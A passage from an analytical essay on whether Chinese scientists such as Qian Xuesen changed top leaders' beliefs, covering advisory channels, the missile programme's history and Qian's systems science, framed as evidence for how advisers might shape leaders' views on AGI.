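# Chinese scientists who shaped top leaders' beliefs about technology, and what the cases imply for AGI

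## What does it mean for a scientist to change a Chinese leader's mind?

Several Chinese scientists have a reputation for changing what the country's top leaders believed. The best known is Qian Xuesen (1911–2009), a rocket engineer who returned from the United States in 1955, worked on China's missiles and spent his later decades promoting a general science of systems. Song Jian (born 1931), a missile-control specialist, made the population projections that, by many accounts, led to the one-child policy of 1980. Chinese scientists now advise the government on artificial intelligence, and the older cases may offer evidence on whether such advisers can shape what the leadership believes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a human. How useful that evidence is depends on what counts as changing a leader's mind, and on whether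 anyone who wasn't present could know that it happened.

### The leaders

The Communist Party holds power in China, and within the Party, power is concentrated in the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials led by its Standing Committee. The Standing Committee had between five and nine members from 1982 to 2011, according to Miller in the *China Leadership Monitor*. The general secretary has been the Party's formal head since 1982, but formal posts are a poor guide to whose opinion mattered. Through the 1980s, the general secretaries answered in practice to Deng Xiaoping, who never held that post.

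| Leader | Position |
|---|---|
| Mao Zedong | Party chairman from the 1940s until his death in 1976 |
| Zhou Enlai | Premier, 1949–1976 |
| Deng Xiaoping | Paramount leader from late 1978 into the early 1990s |
| Chen Yun | Senior economic planner; on the Standing Committee again from 1978 to 1987 |
| Zhao Ziyang | Premier, 1980–1987; general secretary, 1987–1989 |
| Jiang Zemin | General secretary, 1989–2002 |
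| Hu Jintao | General secretary, 2002–2012 |
| Xi Jinping | General secretary since November 2012 |

### How scientists reach them

Some scientists have a patron, a senior official who presents their case to the top leaders. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear and missile programmes, was the patron of the weapons scientists of the Mao years. A patron could offer only limited protection. The historian Zuoyue Wang (2007) recounts in *Science and the State in Modern China* that during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), Nie himself had to send Mao a written self-criticism for failing to put revolution ahead of modernisation.

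Other scientists write to the leadership directly. In February 1984 a group of 32 scientists asked for a Chinese research station in Antarctica, and in March 1986 four senior scientists wrote the letter that led to the 863 Program, a state programme for high technology.

A more routine channel is the internal report, or *neican*, a short classified paper that describes a problem, proposes a solution and names the officials who should act. A leader who takes an interest writes a comment on it, a *pishi*, which officials below him treat as an instruction. One official told Taotao Zhao (2022), in *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, that tens of thousands of reports are sent up each year and that the "core leader" comments on only a few hundred. Until the early 2010s, few academics outside government and Party institutions could use the channel at all. Zhao found that secrecy lets authors be franker than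 they could be in print. But a news report, iNFOnews' *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, quotes the political scientist Dali Yang, who thinks that powerful leaders now live "in cocoons".

A scientist may also hold office himself. Song Jian became head of the State Science and Technology Commission in 1985. The Chinese Academy of Engineering gives engineers similar access on a permanent basis. CSET (2022), a Georgetown University research centre, describes it as a state-run body that advises the government on technology policy. Office can bring a scientist so close to making policy that no official needs persuading. Interviewed by Große-Bley, Schmitz and Bewley (2023) in *China's Nexus of State, Business, and Science*, the Harvard anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh described such a case. China's leading obesity researcher was a former high official in the health ministry,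 and her ties there enabled her to create the country's first two major obesity policies while she also headed the Chinese branch of a nonprofit funded by the food industry.

The most visible channel is the lecture at a Politburo collective study session, where an expert usually speaks and the Party leader closes with remarks. Hu Jintao began the series on 26 December 2002. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, counts 144 sessions up to October 2020 and describes a two-hour format, with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary. Politburo members and Party bodies propose topics, and the general secretary presumably makes the final choice. By Gore's count, only 3 of 77 sessions under Hu and 6 of the first 67 under Xi were on science and technology.

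Experts who lecture to top leaders have little freedom. Wu, Jiang and Li (2011) interviewed several of them for *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*, an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*. A Party historian wrote three or four drafts of his notes before the reviewers approved them. The economist Jia Kang said that speakers could not depart from the approved text. Zhou Dadi, an energy researcher, said that a lecturer had to give policy advice but was "not in the position to persuade the top leaders" to take it. State media would probably play up the experts' role, so these modest accounts deserve some weight.

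The lecturer's role shrank further under Xi. Scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, whereas the speakers in Xi's first term included 35 officials, executives and other non-scholars. Xi has also used his closing remarks to issue policy statements. The newsletter ChinaTalk even argues that organisers choose lecturers to say what Xi already expects. Outsiders see only an official summary, which gives the topic, the lecturer's name and part of the leader's remarks but leaves out the discussion. The full text of Xi's speech at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics came out only in August 2020.

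### Four things that people call influence

Suppose a hydrologist briefs a leader about the groundwater under a northern province. The word "influence" could describe many different effects of that briefing.

- The leader thought that the groundwater would last a century. He leaves the briefing believing that it will last twenty years. The hydrologist has changed a factual belief.
- The leader knew all along that the wells were running dry. After the briefing he puts the problem ahead of a new railway. His priorities have changed, while his picture of the facts has not.
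- The leader signs a ban on new wells. This is a changed policy, and it need not involve a changed mind: perhaps the provincial governors wanted the ban and the briefing gave them an occasion to ask.
- The leader's next speech contains the hydrologist's phrase "aquifer security", and drilling goes on as before. He has borrowed some vocabulary.

Zhou Dadi gave one of two lectures on energy to the Politburo on 27 June 2005, three days before Hu left for talks in Russia that included energy. The following year the government set a binding target in its five-year plan to improve energy efficiency by 20 percent. Zhou told *China Daily* that the lecture laid "a very solid foundation" for such policies. He also recalled Hu saying that the purpose was to give the leaders common ground on energy, not necessarily to change policy. By this account, the lecture informed a shared belief. Its link to the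 efficiency target is an inference from the order of events.

A leader may also pay attention to a report without changing policy. One scholar told Taotao Zhao about two of her reports that had drawn comments from leaders, both of which would count as influence on a CV. On one report, the leader told a named official to have a particular department deal with it, and an investigation followed quickly. On the other, the leader asked the relevant departments to "study" the report, and little happened.

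Borrowed vocabulary is the easiest sign of a scientist's influence to find, because leaders' speeches are public and searchable. But it is the weakest evidence of what a leader believes, since a speechwriter can pick up a phrase without the leader accepting the theory behind it.

### Transmission, selection and justification

When a scientist's advice and a leader's belief match, at least three different histories could have produced the match.

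In *transmission*, the leader comes to hold the belief because the scientist conveyed it. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song Jian influenced China's leaders in this way, persuading them that his solution to population growth was the only way out. She calls the case's insight into elite policy-making "rare", so even a strong advocate of scientists' influence does not present such influence as typical.

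In *selection*, leaders listen to a scientist, or promote him, because he already says what they think. Chinese academics today have strong incentives to agree with leaders. Taotao Zhao found research institutions that paid up to 100,000 yuan, about a year's salary for a Chinese academic in 2018, for a report that drew a comment from a Standing Committee member. Universities counted such a comment as roughly equal to an article in a top-quartile international journal. Zhao concludes that more and more academics adjust their thinking to match the Party elite's. Her evidence comes from the 2010s and from 18 interviews, so it doesn't show what happened under Mao or Deng, when these rewards did not exist.

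In *justification*, leaders use a scientist's work to defend a choice they have already made. Gore describes study sessions under Xi as close to a "political charade", which fits this category because the expert lends authority to a line that Xi then announces.

The three can occur together. A leader may favour an adviser who shares his aims, then learn from that adviser a number that determines how far he pursues them. Such a case involves both selection of the adviser and transmission of the number, so it would be wrong to classify it as only one.

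Four tests help to tell them apart:

- What did the leader believe beforehand? If he had said the same thing years earlier, the scientist did not put the idea there.
- Do the dates fit? The advice has to come before the change. This is a weak test by itself when the leadership picks the subject of the advice, because the subject may be on the agenda for the very reason that a decision is near.
- Was rival advice available? A leader who heard several experts and sided with one has made a choice, and his reasons may show whether the argument moved him or merely suited him. If he heard one expert only, the expert's access may explain more than the argument does.
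- Would the policy probably have come anyway? Foreign pressure, money or an existing plan may have been enough.

The Antarctic letter shows how the tests work. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang, in *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, treats it as a clear success. The dates fit his account, since the scientists wrote on 7 February 1984, several leaders including Zhao Ziyang commented on the letter, and China opened its first Antarctic station a year later. But China had joined the Antarctic Treaty in June 1983 and had no vote under it without a station, so the leaders had a motive before the letter arrived. Wang mentions no expert who argued against the plan. The obstacle was money. The scientists asked for 110 million yuan over ten years, at a time when the government wanted its funds for economic modernisation, and the leaders approved a smaller budget. The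 letter probably raised the station's priority and may have brought it forward by years, but it is harder to identify any belief about the world that the leaders held in March 1984 and had not held when they joined the treaty.

### The limits of the sources

Applying these tests to the more famous cases requires knowing what leaders thought and when, and the record is thin. Zuoyue Wang wrote in 2007 that historians in China lacked ready access to government archives and had political reasons to avoid judging Party policy. Many kept to biographies and histories of institutions. Of 977 books on the history of science that Chinese publishers brought out between 1977 and 1997, 742 dealt with ancient China. Wang also saw access improving, and the Party itself sometimes releases material. Miller, for example, used a chronicle of Deng's political life that disclosed previously restricted information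 about scores of top-level meetings. Such chronicles are more useful for checking dates than for establishing motives, because official compilers decide what goes in.

Much of the remaining testimony comes from the scientists. Greenhalgh told Große-Bley and colleagues that she traced the origins of the one-child policy mainly through Chinese journals of the period and interviews, including many hours with the policy's scientific architects. She said that scientists are often much more willing to talk than officials, and that most of the researchers she knew saw the times they had influenced official policy as the high points of their careers. Scientists are well placed to report what they told the leadership, but they have less direct knowledge of whether the leadership believed them, and they have a motive to think it did.

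Another problem with Qian's case is that the state made him a hero. It gave him a series of honours between 1991 and 2001, and Ning Wang (2011) argues in *The Making of an Intellectual Hero* that it did so more because he was politically loyal and the Party wanted a role model for intellectuals than because of his work on rockets. The centrepiece of the museum devoted to Qian is a missile over 21 metres long, and Krige (2018) found that the panels around it stress his dedication to the nation and to Marxism.

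The biographies come largely from the same circle. Tu Yuanji, who served as Qian's secretary, had published five versions of Qian's life by the time Ning Wang wrote. Ning Wang compared three popular biographies with a 1991 life by Wang Shouyun and found "massive borrowing". When he asked Qian's son in 2008 about stories in two of the popular books, the son said he had never heard them from his father. Four books that repeat the same passage are only one source, and a reader who counts them as four will greatly overestimate the evidence for a story about Qian and Mao.

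Finally, writers on this subject mostly study scientists who succeeded. In all six of Wang Shaoguang's cases, the leadership adopted most or all of what the advisers wanted, and several of those advisers later received national honours. But Chinese universities sent government agencies 25,805 advisory reports in 2019 alone, by Taotao Zhao's figures. Agencies accepted 11,539 of them, and acceptance did not guarantee action. The six cases show that a letter or report can come before a national programme, but not how often similar letters had no effect. Without knowing that, nobody can say how much a scientist's access to a leader raises the chance that the leader will believe him.

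## Did Qian Xuesen persuade Mao to build strategic weapons?

Qian Xuesen could not have persuaded Mao to build the atomic bomb, because Mao decided to build it before Qian returned to China. The Party leadership approved a nuclear weapons programme on 15 January 1955, when Qian was still in California and the American government was preventing him from leaving the United States. He reached China on 8 October that year. The case for his influence on missiles is much stronger. China had no missile programme when he arrived, and exactly a year later it had a missile research academy with Qian as its director.

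| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1954 | Mao asks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for nuclear help |
| 15 January 1955 | The leadership approves a nuclear weapons programme |
| 8 October 1955 | Qian returns to China |
| 17 February 1956 | Qian sends the leadership a proposal on aviation and rocketry |
| 26 May 1956 | Zhou Enlai announces the decision to develop missiles |
| 8 October 1956 | The missile academy opens under Qian |
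| March 1962 | The first DF-2 missile crashes |
| 29 June 1964 | A redesigned DF-2 flies |
| 16 October 1964 | China tests an atomic bomb |
| 27 October 1966 | A missile carries a live nuclear warhead to its target |
| 24 April 1970 | China launches its first satellite |

### What Mao already thought about the bomb

In August 1946 Mao called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger". The article *China's Nuclear Programme* describes him as "previously derisive" about it, which would imply that he later changed his mind. But the historians Shen and Xia (2012) argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that although Mao did believe that people rather than weapons decide wars, he also wanted to keep American threats from frightening the Party's rank and file. He could therefore have made the remark while wanting the bomb himself.

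Mao's later conduct fits that reading. In early 1950 Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet atomic test, hoping to impress him with the protection Soviet weapons could give China. Shen and Xia argue that the film instead strengthened Mao's resolve to have a Chinese bomb. The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War, and again after Chinese guns shelled the Nationalist-held island of Jinmen in September 1954. The following month Mao told Khrushchev that he was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. Khrushchev, taken by surprise, advised him to spend the money on the economy and offered only a small research reactor. On 23 October Mao told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China had "just started scientific research" on the atomic bomb.

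American threats were not Mao's only reason for wanting the bomb. In *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, Zuoyue Wang (2015) finds that Mao did not expect a major war for about a decade. In January 1956 Mao told visiting Yugoslav journalists that peace might last ten years. By Wang's account, Mao wanted the bomb partly to help keep that peace and partly for national prestige. That April he told other leaders that China needed the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied by others". Mao did not need a scientist to give him any of these reasons, and he had already acted on them in 1954.

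### The briefing of January 1955

Li Siguang, Liu Jie and Qian Sanqiang reported to the leadership on 15 January 1955, at an enlarged meeting of the Party's Central Secretariat. Li, a geologist, was the minister of geology, and Liu was his deputy. Qian Sanqiang, a nuclear physicist trained in Paris, headed the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. He was not closely related to Qian Xuesen.

The subject was uranium, which prospectors had recently made progress in finding in Liaoning, in the north-east, and Guangxi, in the south. China Brief's *CCP Celebrates 50 Years of Nuclear Achievements* reports that the scientists presented a sample of ore and that the find excited Mao. Domestic ore mattered because a country that had to import uranium needed its supplier's consent to build a bomb.

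Historians know more about Mao's reply than about the scientists' reports. According to Shen and Xia, he said that the leadership had been too busy to attend to the matter but would have to sooner or later, and that China would succeed if it put the matter on the agenda. He thought Soviet help made success certain, but that China could manage without it: "As long as we have people and resources, we can create miracles!" Those at the meeting then approved the weapons programme, code-named 02.

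The briefing probably made Mao more confident that a bomb was feasible. He could learn from it that China had ore and physicists able to start work, which he would have had trouble judging for himself. Yet the leaders held the meeting because the uranium finds had already caught their attention. Soviet help was also coming. On 17 January Moscow publicly offered China reactors, accelerators and fissile material for peaceful research. Shen and Xia think the Chinese meeting apparently prompted the announcement, but Mao was already speaking of Soviet assistance on the 15th. Two weeks later Zhou Enlai told the State Council, China's cabinet, that the leadership had discussed the offer internally "many times" (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, 1955).

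So if any scientists influenced Mao's decision on the bomb, they were Li Siguang and Qian Sanqiang, who did it by shaping his estimate of whether China could build one and how soon. Zhou's address shows how quickly the government turned that estimate into a staffing plan. He wanted physicists moved out of university administration, including one at Zhejiang University whom the government had long tried and failed to transfer. He also wanted the roughly 80,000 workers in three ministries' drilling teams to learn to recognize uranium ore.

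### Qian's return

Qian Xuesen left for the United States in 1935 and earned a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). According to *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014), he then helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, held a Caltech chair in jet propulsion and advised the US Army Air Forces, which gave him the temporary rank of colonel. At the end of the Second World War, the Americans sent him to Germany to inspect V-2 rockets and question their engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He also worked on *Toward New Horizons*, a plan for the future of American air power.

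In 1950 American officials accused Qian of having been a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years while his knowledge went out of date. Talks between American and Chinese ambassadors in Geneva led to his release in 1955. Zhou Enlai later said that the talks had produced little else, but that winning back Qian "alone made the talks worthwhile".

Zhou's remark also shows that Chinese leaders wanted a rocket engineer before they had heard Qian's advice. The best-known story about Qian's first weeks back in China suggests the same. In November 1955 General Chen Geng, who ran the army's engineering institute in Harbin, asked him whether China could build missiles, and Qian answered that the Chinese were no less able than foreigners. Chen raised the subject, which matters more here than the answer Qian's admirers emphasize.

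### Missiles before aircraft

Qian advised the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, on short-range guided missiles within a few months of his return. On 20 January 1956 Peng told a meeting of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, that China would develop rockets for air defence and for launching at sea, with or without Soviet help. Qian's written proposal followed on 17 February. Its title referred to a "national defense and aviation industry", and it covered the leadership, research, design and production that both aircraft and rockets would need. The leadership acted on it quickly:

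- On 14 March Zhou chaired a meeting on the proposal, and the Defence Ministry set up an Aviation Industry Commission under Marshal Nie Rongzhen.
- On 10 May Nie submitted a plan for missile research.
- On 26 May Zhou told the Military Commission that China should start before everything was ready and concentrate on one breakthrough.
- On 8 October the Defence Ministry opened its missile research academy, soon renamed the Fifth Academy, with Qian as director.

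Peng, the defence minister, made his statement a month before the proposal, so he did not first learn about missiles from that document. He may have learned about them from his earlier conversations with Qian. The proposal certainly gave the leadership a way to organise an industry that no one else in China had seen from the inside.

Qian's clearest success came in the twelve-year science plan, which covered research from 1956 to 1967. The idea of national planning came from a Soviet adviser to the Academy of Sciences, the soil scientist V. A. Kovda, who proposed it in January 1955. Wang argues that the nuclear decision of the same month was the government's main reason for taking it up. About 1,000 scientists suggested problems for the plan, and some 600 specialists then spent four to five months living in a Beijing hotel while they turned the suggestions into a single document. Qian headed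 the drafting group, wrote the sections on aircraft and missiles, and lectured his colleagues on power generation and communications.

The planners had to decide whether to develop aircraft or missiles first. The great powers had relied on bombers for decades to hit distant targets, and China's air force was still young. Qian argued that missiles would be faster and easier to make. A bomber's engines and frame need materials that can withstand years of heat and stress over hundreds of flights, which Chinese industry could not yet produce, while a missile only has to survive one flight. Wang writes that this argument won the debate. His account cites two works about Qian, so it may favour him, but the planners did weigh a serious alternative.

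Erickson also attributes the choice to the short range of China's H-6 bomber, which could not reach Moscow or Washington from any Chinese base. But China didn't have the H-6 in 1956, so its range helps explain why missiles kept their priority more than why they first got it. By early 1960 the Military Commission was putting missiles ahead even of the atomic bomb.

The success of Qian's plan depended partly on Soviet help. When Beijing asked for missile assistance in August 1956, the Soviet leadership offered little beyond training, including places for 50 Chinese students, which left Nie "very disappointed". A year later Khrushchev needed Mao's backing after rivals had tried and failed to remove him, and on 15 October 1957 the two countries signed an agreement on missiles and nuclear weapons. Qian had travelled to Moscow with the Chinese delegation, but Shen and Xia attribute the shift in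 Soviet policy to Khrushchev's political debt to Mao. The Soviet Union sent 11 R-2 rockets and about 100 experts. Chinese factories learned to build missiles by copying the R-2, and on 5 November 1960, ten weeks after the last Soviet advisers had left, China launched its own copy, the DF-1.

### Zhou and Nie as patrons

Zhou Enlai, unlike Qian, had the power to move specialists between ministries, and he ordered that the new academy get priority for scarce ones. On 29 May 1956, Nie and the heads of 33 agencies agreed to transfer 30 senior experts and more than 100 new graduates. Chen Geng promised the academy anyone it named from his institute, and others too.

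Zhou had known scientists well since the war against Japan, when he ran the Party's southern bureau and built ties with intellectuals there. Mao trusted intellectuals much less. At a conference in January 1956, he defended them against officials who thought the Party could do without them, but his reason was that China needed people who could build advanced machines. Zhou went further at the same conference and declared that most intellectuals already belonged to the working class. In 1957, Mao turned against intellectuals in the Anti-Rightist campaign.

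The weapons scientists needed protection from then on, and Nie provided much of it. He ruled that five-sixths of working hours at the Fifth Academy should go to research and the rest to politics or manual labour. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's 1958–1960 campaign to industrialise at impossible speed, he resisted demands for missiles too ambitious to build. When famine followed, the navy and several military regions supplied extra food, and Nie made sure it went to technical staff. In 1961 he stopped zealous officials from expelling politically suspect recruits.

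Some leaders asked that year whether a starving country could afford such weapons. Participants at a conference in Beidaihe agreed to continue, and Mao approved. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, was strongly in favour. He told Nie that he would be "in a better position" if China had bombs, missiles and supersonic aircraft. Chen could make this diplomatic argument without Qian's help.

### The DF-2 failure and the overall design department

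The DF-2 was China's first attempt to improve on the Soviet missile design rather than copy it. The first one launched crashed shortly after liftoff in March 1962 (usually dated to the 21st, though Erickson gives the 31st). Qian flew to the test site to direct the investigation.

A long, thin rocket bends in flight. The DF-2's designers had not allowed properly for this bending, and the resulting vibration damaged the engine, whose structure was too weak. Erickson describes the cause as a flaw in the general design and writes that the engineers did not yet understand how a missile's subsystems affect one another. Such a fault is easy to miss when each team checks only its own work, because testing the engine on a stand and the empty body separately does not show what happens when the two shake together.

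The Fifth Academy responded by changing how it designed missiles. The Chinese space programme still uses a three-part management model that is usually traced to regulations the academy issued in November 1962.

- An *overall design department* designs the missile as a whole. It starts from the required range, payload and accuracy, works out what each subsystem must achieve within what weight, and settles conflicts between the teams.
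- A chain of designers carries technical responsibility. A chief designer answers for the whole missile. Below him, other chief designers answer for the engine, the guidance system and so on, down to the people who design single parts.
- A separate administrative command handles staff, money, materials and deadlines.

Suppose the guidance team finds its equipment will weigh ten kilograms more than planned. Without the new system, the engineers might install it anyway and leave the engine team to discover the problem later. Under the new system, they take the problem to the overall design department, which can lighten the body, accept a shorter range or tell the guidance team to try again. The chief designer makes the technical decision. If the change requires a new alloy by June, the administrative commander has to find it, but he cannot approve the old alloy just because it is in stock.

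Qian deserves much of the credit for this approach, but he was not its only source. In 1962 he also recommended the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, an American scheduling method that the US Navy had used to build the Polaris missile. It lays out every task in one chart so that managers can see which delays will hold up the rest. But Soviet rocketry had long relied on chief designers, and according to Erickson, the Fifth Academy had begun to review its methods under Nie's guidance before the crash. Nie wanted three generations of missiles in progress at any time, one in testing, one in design and one in research.

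The redesigned DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964, and all eight tests of 1964 and 1965 succeeded. Better management probably helped, but after the 1962 crash the government also moved money from other fields into missiles and sped up the construction of test facilities. A team that can test its parts properly on the ground will lose fewer rockets under almost any system of management. Qian came to see the overall design department as a model for governing far more than rocket development, an idea he promoted after 1978.

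### Satellites and the fatherhood of the bomb

Qian's part in the satellite programme is harder to separate from outside events. Erickson writes that in early 1956 Qian urged military leaders to make satellites and launch vehicles a national priority, and that they quickly did so. But the evidence he quotes, Peng's statement of January 1956, is about rockets for defence. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and in May 1958 Mao declared that China should make satellites too. The Academy of Sciences formed a planning group under Qian, with the geophysicist Zhao Jiuzhang as a deputy. Within months the leadership postponed the project because the country could not afford it. Zhao and Qian each appealed for its revival around the start of 1965, after the DF-2 had flown and China had tested a nuclear bomb, and the government agreed. China launched its first satellite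 in 1970.

The Chinese call these programmes collectively "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The "two bombs" were originally the atomic bomb and the guided missile, because the Chinese word for bomb, *dan*, also forms part of the word for missile. The shared name makes it harder to tell who did what. In 1999 the state awarded medals to 23 scientists, including Qian Xuesen and Qian Sanqiang, for the programmes as a whole.

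Other scientists led the work on China's atomic bomb, though popular accounts often wrongly call Qian Xuesen its father. Erickson, citing Iris Chang's biography of Qian Xuesen, notes that he had some involvement in the nuclear programme but apparently played no decisive role. Qian Sanqiang built up the institute from which much of the programme grew and recruited many of its leaders. Zhu Guangya directed the technical work on the bomb. Deng Jiaxian led its theoretical design, and Peng Huanwu also worked on the theory. Wang Ganchang, who had spent more than three years at the Soviet bloc's joint nuclear institute in Dubna, led much of the experimental work on detonation. Yu Min was central to the design of the hydrogen bomb that China tested in 1967. China combined Qian Xuesen's missile work with theirs on 27 October 1966, when a version of the DF-2 missile carried a live nuclear warhead 800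 kilometres and the warhead exploded over its target.

### How far Mao's own beliefs changed

Qian had the leaders' attention. Li Jin, who had worked under him, told Chang that Qian made the proposals and advised both Mao and Zhou: "They listened to him. He got us the funding." Li knew that the funding came, but he couldn't see what Mao had thought before Qian advised him. Qian also tutored Mao in science in 1964, but that was eight years after the decision to build missiles.

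Mao's own remarks from 1956 are a better test, because they show which weapons he had in mind. On 20 January, the day Peng spoke to the Military Commission about rockets, Mao told Party officials why they needed intellectuals. His example of modern war was a supersonic aircraft flying at 18,000 metres. In April he listed aircraft, artillery and atomic bombs. By November, Qian had made his proposal, the science plan had been debated and the missile academy had been founded. That month Zhou passed on Mao's instruction to slow the growth of the defence industry in general but press ahead with a few things, which now included missiles as well as the atomic bomb and long-range aircraft.

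The sequence is consistent with Qian having changed Mao's priorities, probably through Peng, Zhou and Nie. The change seems to have been limited, since Mao had not given up on bombers even after the planners put missiles first. Qian may also have changed a factual belief by persuading Mao that a poor country could build missiles sooner than good aircraft, an engineering judgement that few people in China were qualified to give. But to show that Qian converted Mao, a historian would need evidence that Mao had previously doubted missiles. Mao's use of aircraft as an example in a speech about intellectuals shows only which weapon came to mind first.

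## How did Qian's systems science enter the leaders' language?

By the late 1970s Qian believed that China could govern itself much as it had built missiles, with experts designing the whole before anyone worked on the parts. Chinese leaders now use similar language. They describe reform as "complex systems engineering", and in 2020 the Party made a "systems mindset" one of its official principles. *A Complex Systems Engineering Undertaking*, a 2024 study from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, says Qian's ideas "have had a profound impact on generations of CCP leaders". His words, or words very like them, did reach the leaders, but it is much more doubtful that his method did, and the leaders had other reasons to talk about society as a connected whole.

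### Engineering cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies, in 1948. Qian took it up after he lost his security clearance in 1950. ChinaFile's *The American-Trained Rocket Scientist Who Shaped China's Surveillance System*, an excerpt from a book by the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin, describes him studying it at home in Los Angeles while the FBI tracked him. Song and Lü, in *钱学森系统工程思想的历史启迪和现实意义*, quote his later explanation that China would rise one day and would then need the newest technology to industrialise fast. That may be true, but losing access to classified rocket research was reason enough for him to choose a subject with an open literature.

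Qian's *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) covered only the parts of cybernetics useful for designing guided or controlled machines. The basic idea is feedback, which means measuring the error and correcting in proportion to it. Suppose the wind would push an uncorrected missile 10 degrees off its heading. Without forecasting the wind, an autopilot can measure the remaining error, e, and steer back by K times that amount. The error settles where e = 10 − Ke, which gives e = 10/(1 + K). If K is 9, the missile ends up 1 degree off course.

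Making K very large is risky because measuring and steering take time. A strong correction that arrives late pushes the missile past its intended heading, the next one pushes it back too far, and the swings can grow until the missile is out of control. Qian devoted one chapter to systems with delays and another, which drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, to building reliable machines out of unreliable parts.

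Governments face both problems. A ministry that cuts grain purchases because last year's harvest was large may do so just as this year's harvest fails. Qian did not make that comparison in 1954, and his book offers no theory of government.

### From missiles to society

On 27 September 1978 Qian published an article in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* titled, in translation, "The Technology of Organisation and Management: Systems Engineering". He wrote it with Xu Guozhi, a specialist in operations research, and his future biographer Wang Shouyun. They defined a system as a whole that has a particular function, consists of parts that interact and depend on one another, and usually belongs to a larger system. *系统理论概述*, a textbook chapter on systems theory for managers, still gives almost the same definition.

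By that definition, a missile, a railway and a ministry are all systems. The three argued that the same techniques for planning, designing and testing would work for all of them, and they proposed the missile programme's overall design department as the model. The article appeared three months before the Party meeting that began the reform era. After a decade in which politics had ranked above expertise, leaders wanted to modernise quickly. Qian, the country's most famous engineer, was telling them that management was also a technology and that China had already mastered it in one industry.

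In 1979 Qian went further. In an article that year, he and the economist Wu Jiapei proposed a "social engineering" for the whole of socialist construction. They meant something closer to national planning than to the manipulation the phrase suggests in English. Planners would treat industry, farming, transport and education as parts of a single design and use computers to compare versions of it.

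A missile designer starts from a required range and payload, but a country has no such specification. More steel may mean less housing, and engineers can't calculate how much housing a tonne of steel is worth. Qian left such choices to the Party and gave experts the job of working out how to achieve what it wanted. Leaders could therefore adopt his language without giving up any power.

### Open complex giant systems

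Over the next decade Qian came to think that society was harder to engineer than this. In 1990 he published an article in the *Chinese Journal of Nature* with Yu Jingyuan, a systems engineer from the space industry, and Dai Ruwei of the Academy of Sciences. They described society as an "open complex giant system".

- *Giant* means that the system has a huge number of parts, from thousands upwards.
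- *Complex* means that the parts are of many kinds, sit at different levels and affect one another in different ways.
- *Open* means that the system exchanges energy, matter or information with its surroundings.

Qian's examples of open complex giant systems included society, the human nervous system and the galaxy. The air in a sealed flask is also giant, because it contains a vast number of molecules, but it is not complex. Its molecules behave so much alike that a physicist can measure the temperature without tracking each one. The farmers, bankers and provincial governors in a society differ too much to be averaged in this way.

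The missile engineers' methods stop working when a system has too many parts. A design department can check every pair of ten subsystems for conflicts, because there are only 45 pairs, but ten thousand subsystems form almost 50 million. A system of 300 parts, each with two possible states, has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. According to ChinaFile, Qian wrote that "not even a supercomputer is up to the task" and that future computers would not be either. He concluded that human experts had to compensate for the limits of the mathematics.

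### Meta-synthesis

The 1990 article called this combination of experts, data and models "meta-synthesis from the qualitative to the quantitative", and presented a study of food subsidies as a success. From 1979 the state paid farmers more for their grain but kept selling it to city residents at the old low price, and covered the difference from its budget. Raising the city price would save the state money but make urban workers poorer, so the government would probably have to raise wages too. The following sketch applies Qian's steps to this problem, using invented numbers.

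1. Experts frame the problem. Economists, price officials and grain managers suggest raising the city price by 0.10 yuan a kilogram and compensating households for part of the loss. They also list what might go wrong, such as factories charging more for their goods to cover the higher wages.
2. Models test the suggestion. If the cities buy 50 billion kilograms a year, the price rise brings in 5 billion yuan. If the state pays back a fraction c of what households lose, it keeps (1 − c) × 5 billion. Full compensation saves nothing, while 60 percent compensation saves 2 billion. The modellers then add equations for wages, factory costs and other prices, and run many combinations of price and compensation.
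3. Experts judge the result. One of them objects that families will hoard grain as soon as they hear of the increase, whereas the model assumes that they will buy the same amount each month. The modellers add hoarding and run it again. The rounds continue until the experts find the answer credible.

The third step catches errors that a modeller would miss, but it's also a weakness, because a government can fully test a recommendation on grain prices only by adopting it. Meta-synthesis therefore stops when the experts agree, and they may agree because they started with the same mistaken assumption. A leader who chooses the experts can also influence the answer. In this case, the government freed many other food prices in 1985 but did not raise the price of rationed grain in the cities until 1991. The timing depended on how much discontent the leaders were willing to risk, which they could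 not work out from a model.

In 1992 Qian proposed a permanent facility for this kind of work, which would link experts to databases and computer models. Its usual English name is "hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering". Dai Ruwei later led a state-funded project to build one for decisions about the national economy, but it had limited success. Almost thirty years after the proposal, *综合集成研讨厅体系起源、发展现状与趋势* (Wang, Zheng and Liu, 2021) was still surveying its development in a journal of automation. If the leaders had adopted Qian's method as well as his vocabulary, the planning agencies would probably have been using such a system routinely.

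### Touching the stones

The reformers of the 1980s instead tried a change in one place and extended it if it worked. Their slogan for this was "crossing the river by touching the stones", which Chen Yun used in 1980 and which later became attached to Deng. People's Daily's *统筹协调，上下呼应闯险滩* (2013) lists national reforms that started this way, including household farming, which began in the village of Xiaogang in Anhui, and the opening of Shenzhen to foreign business.

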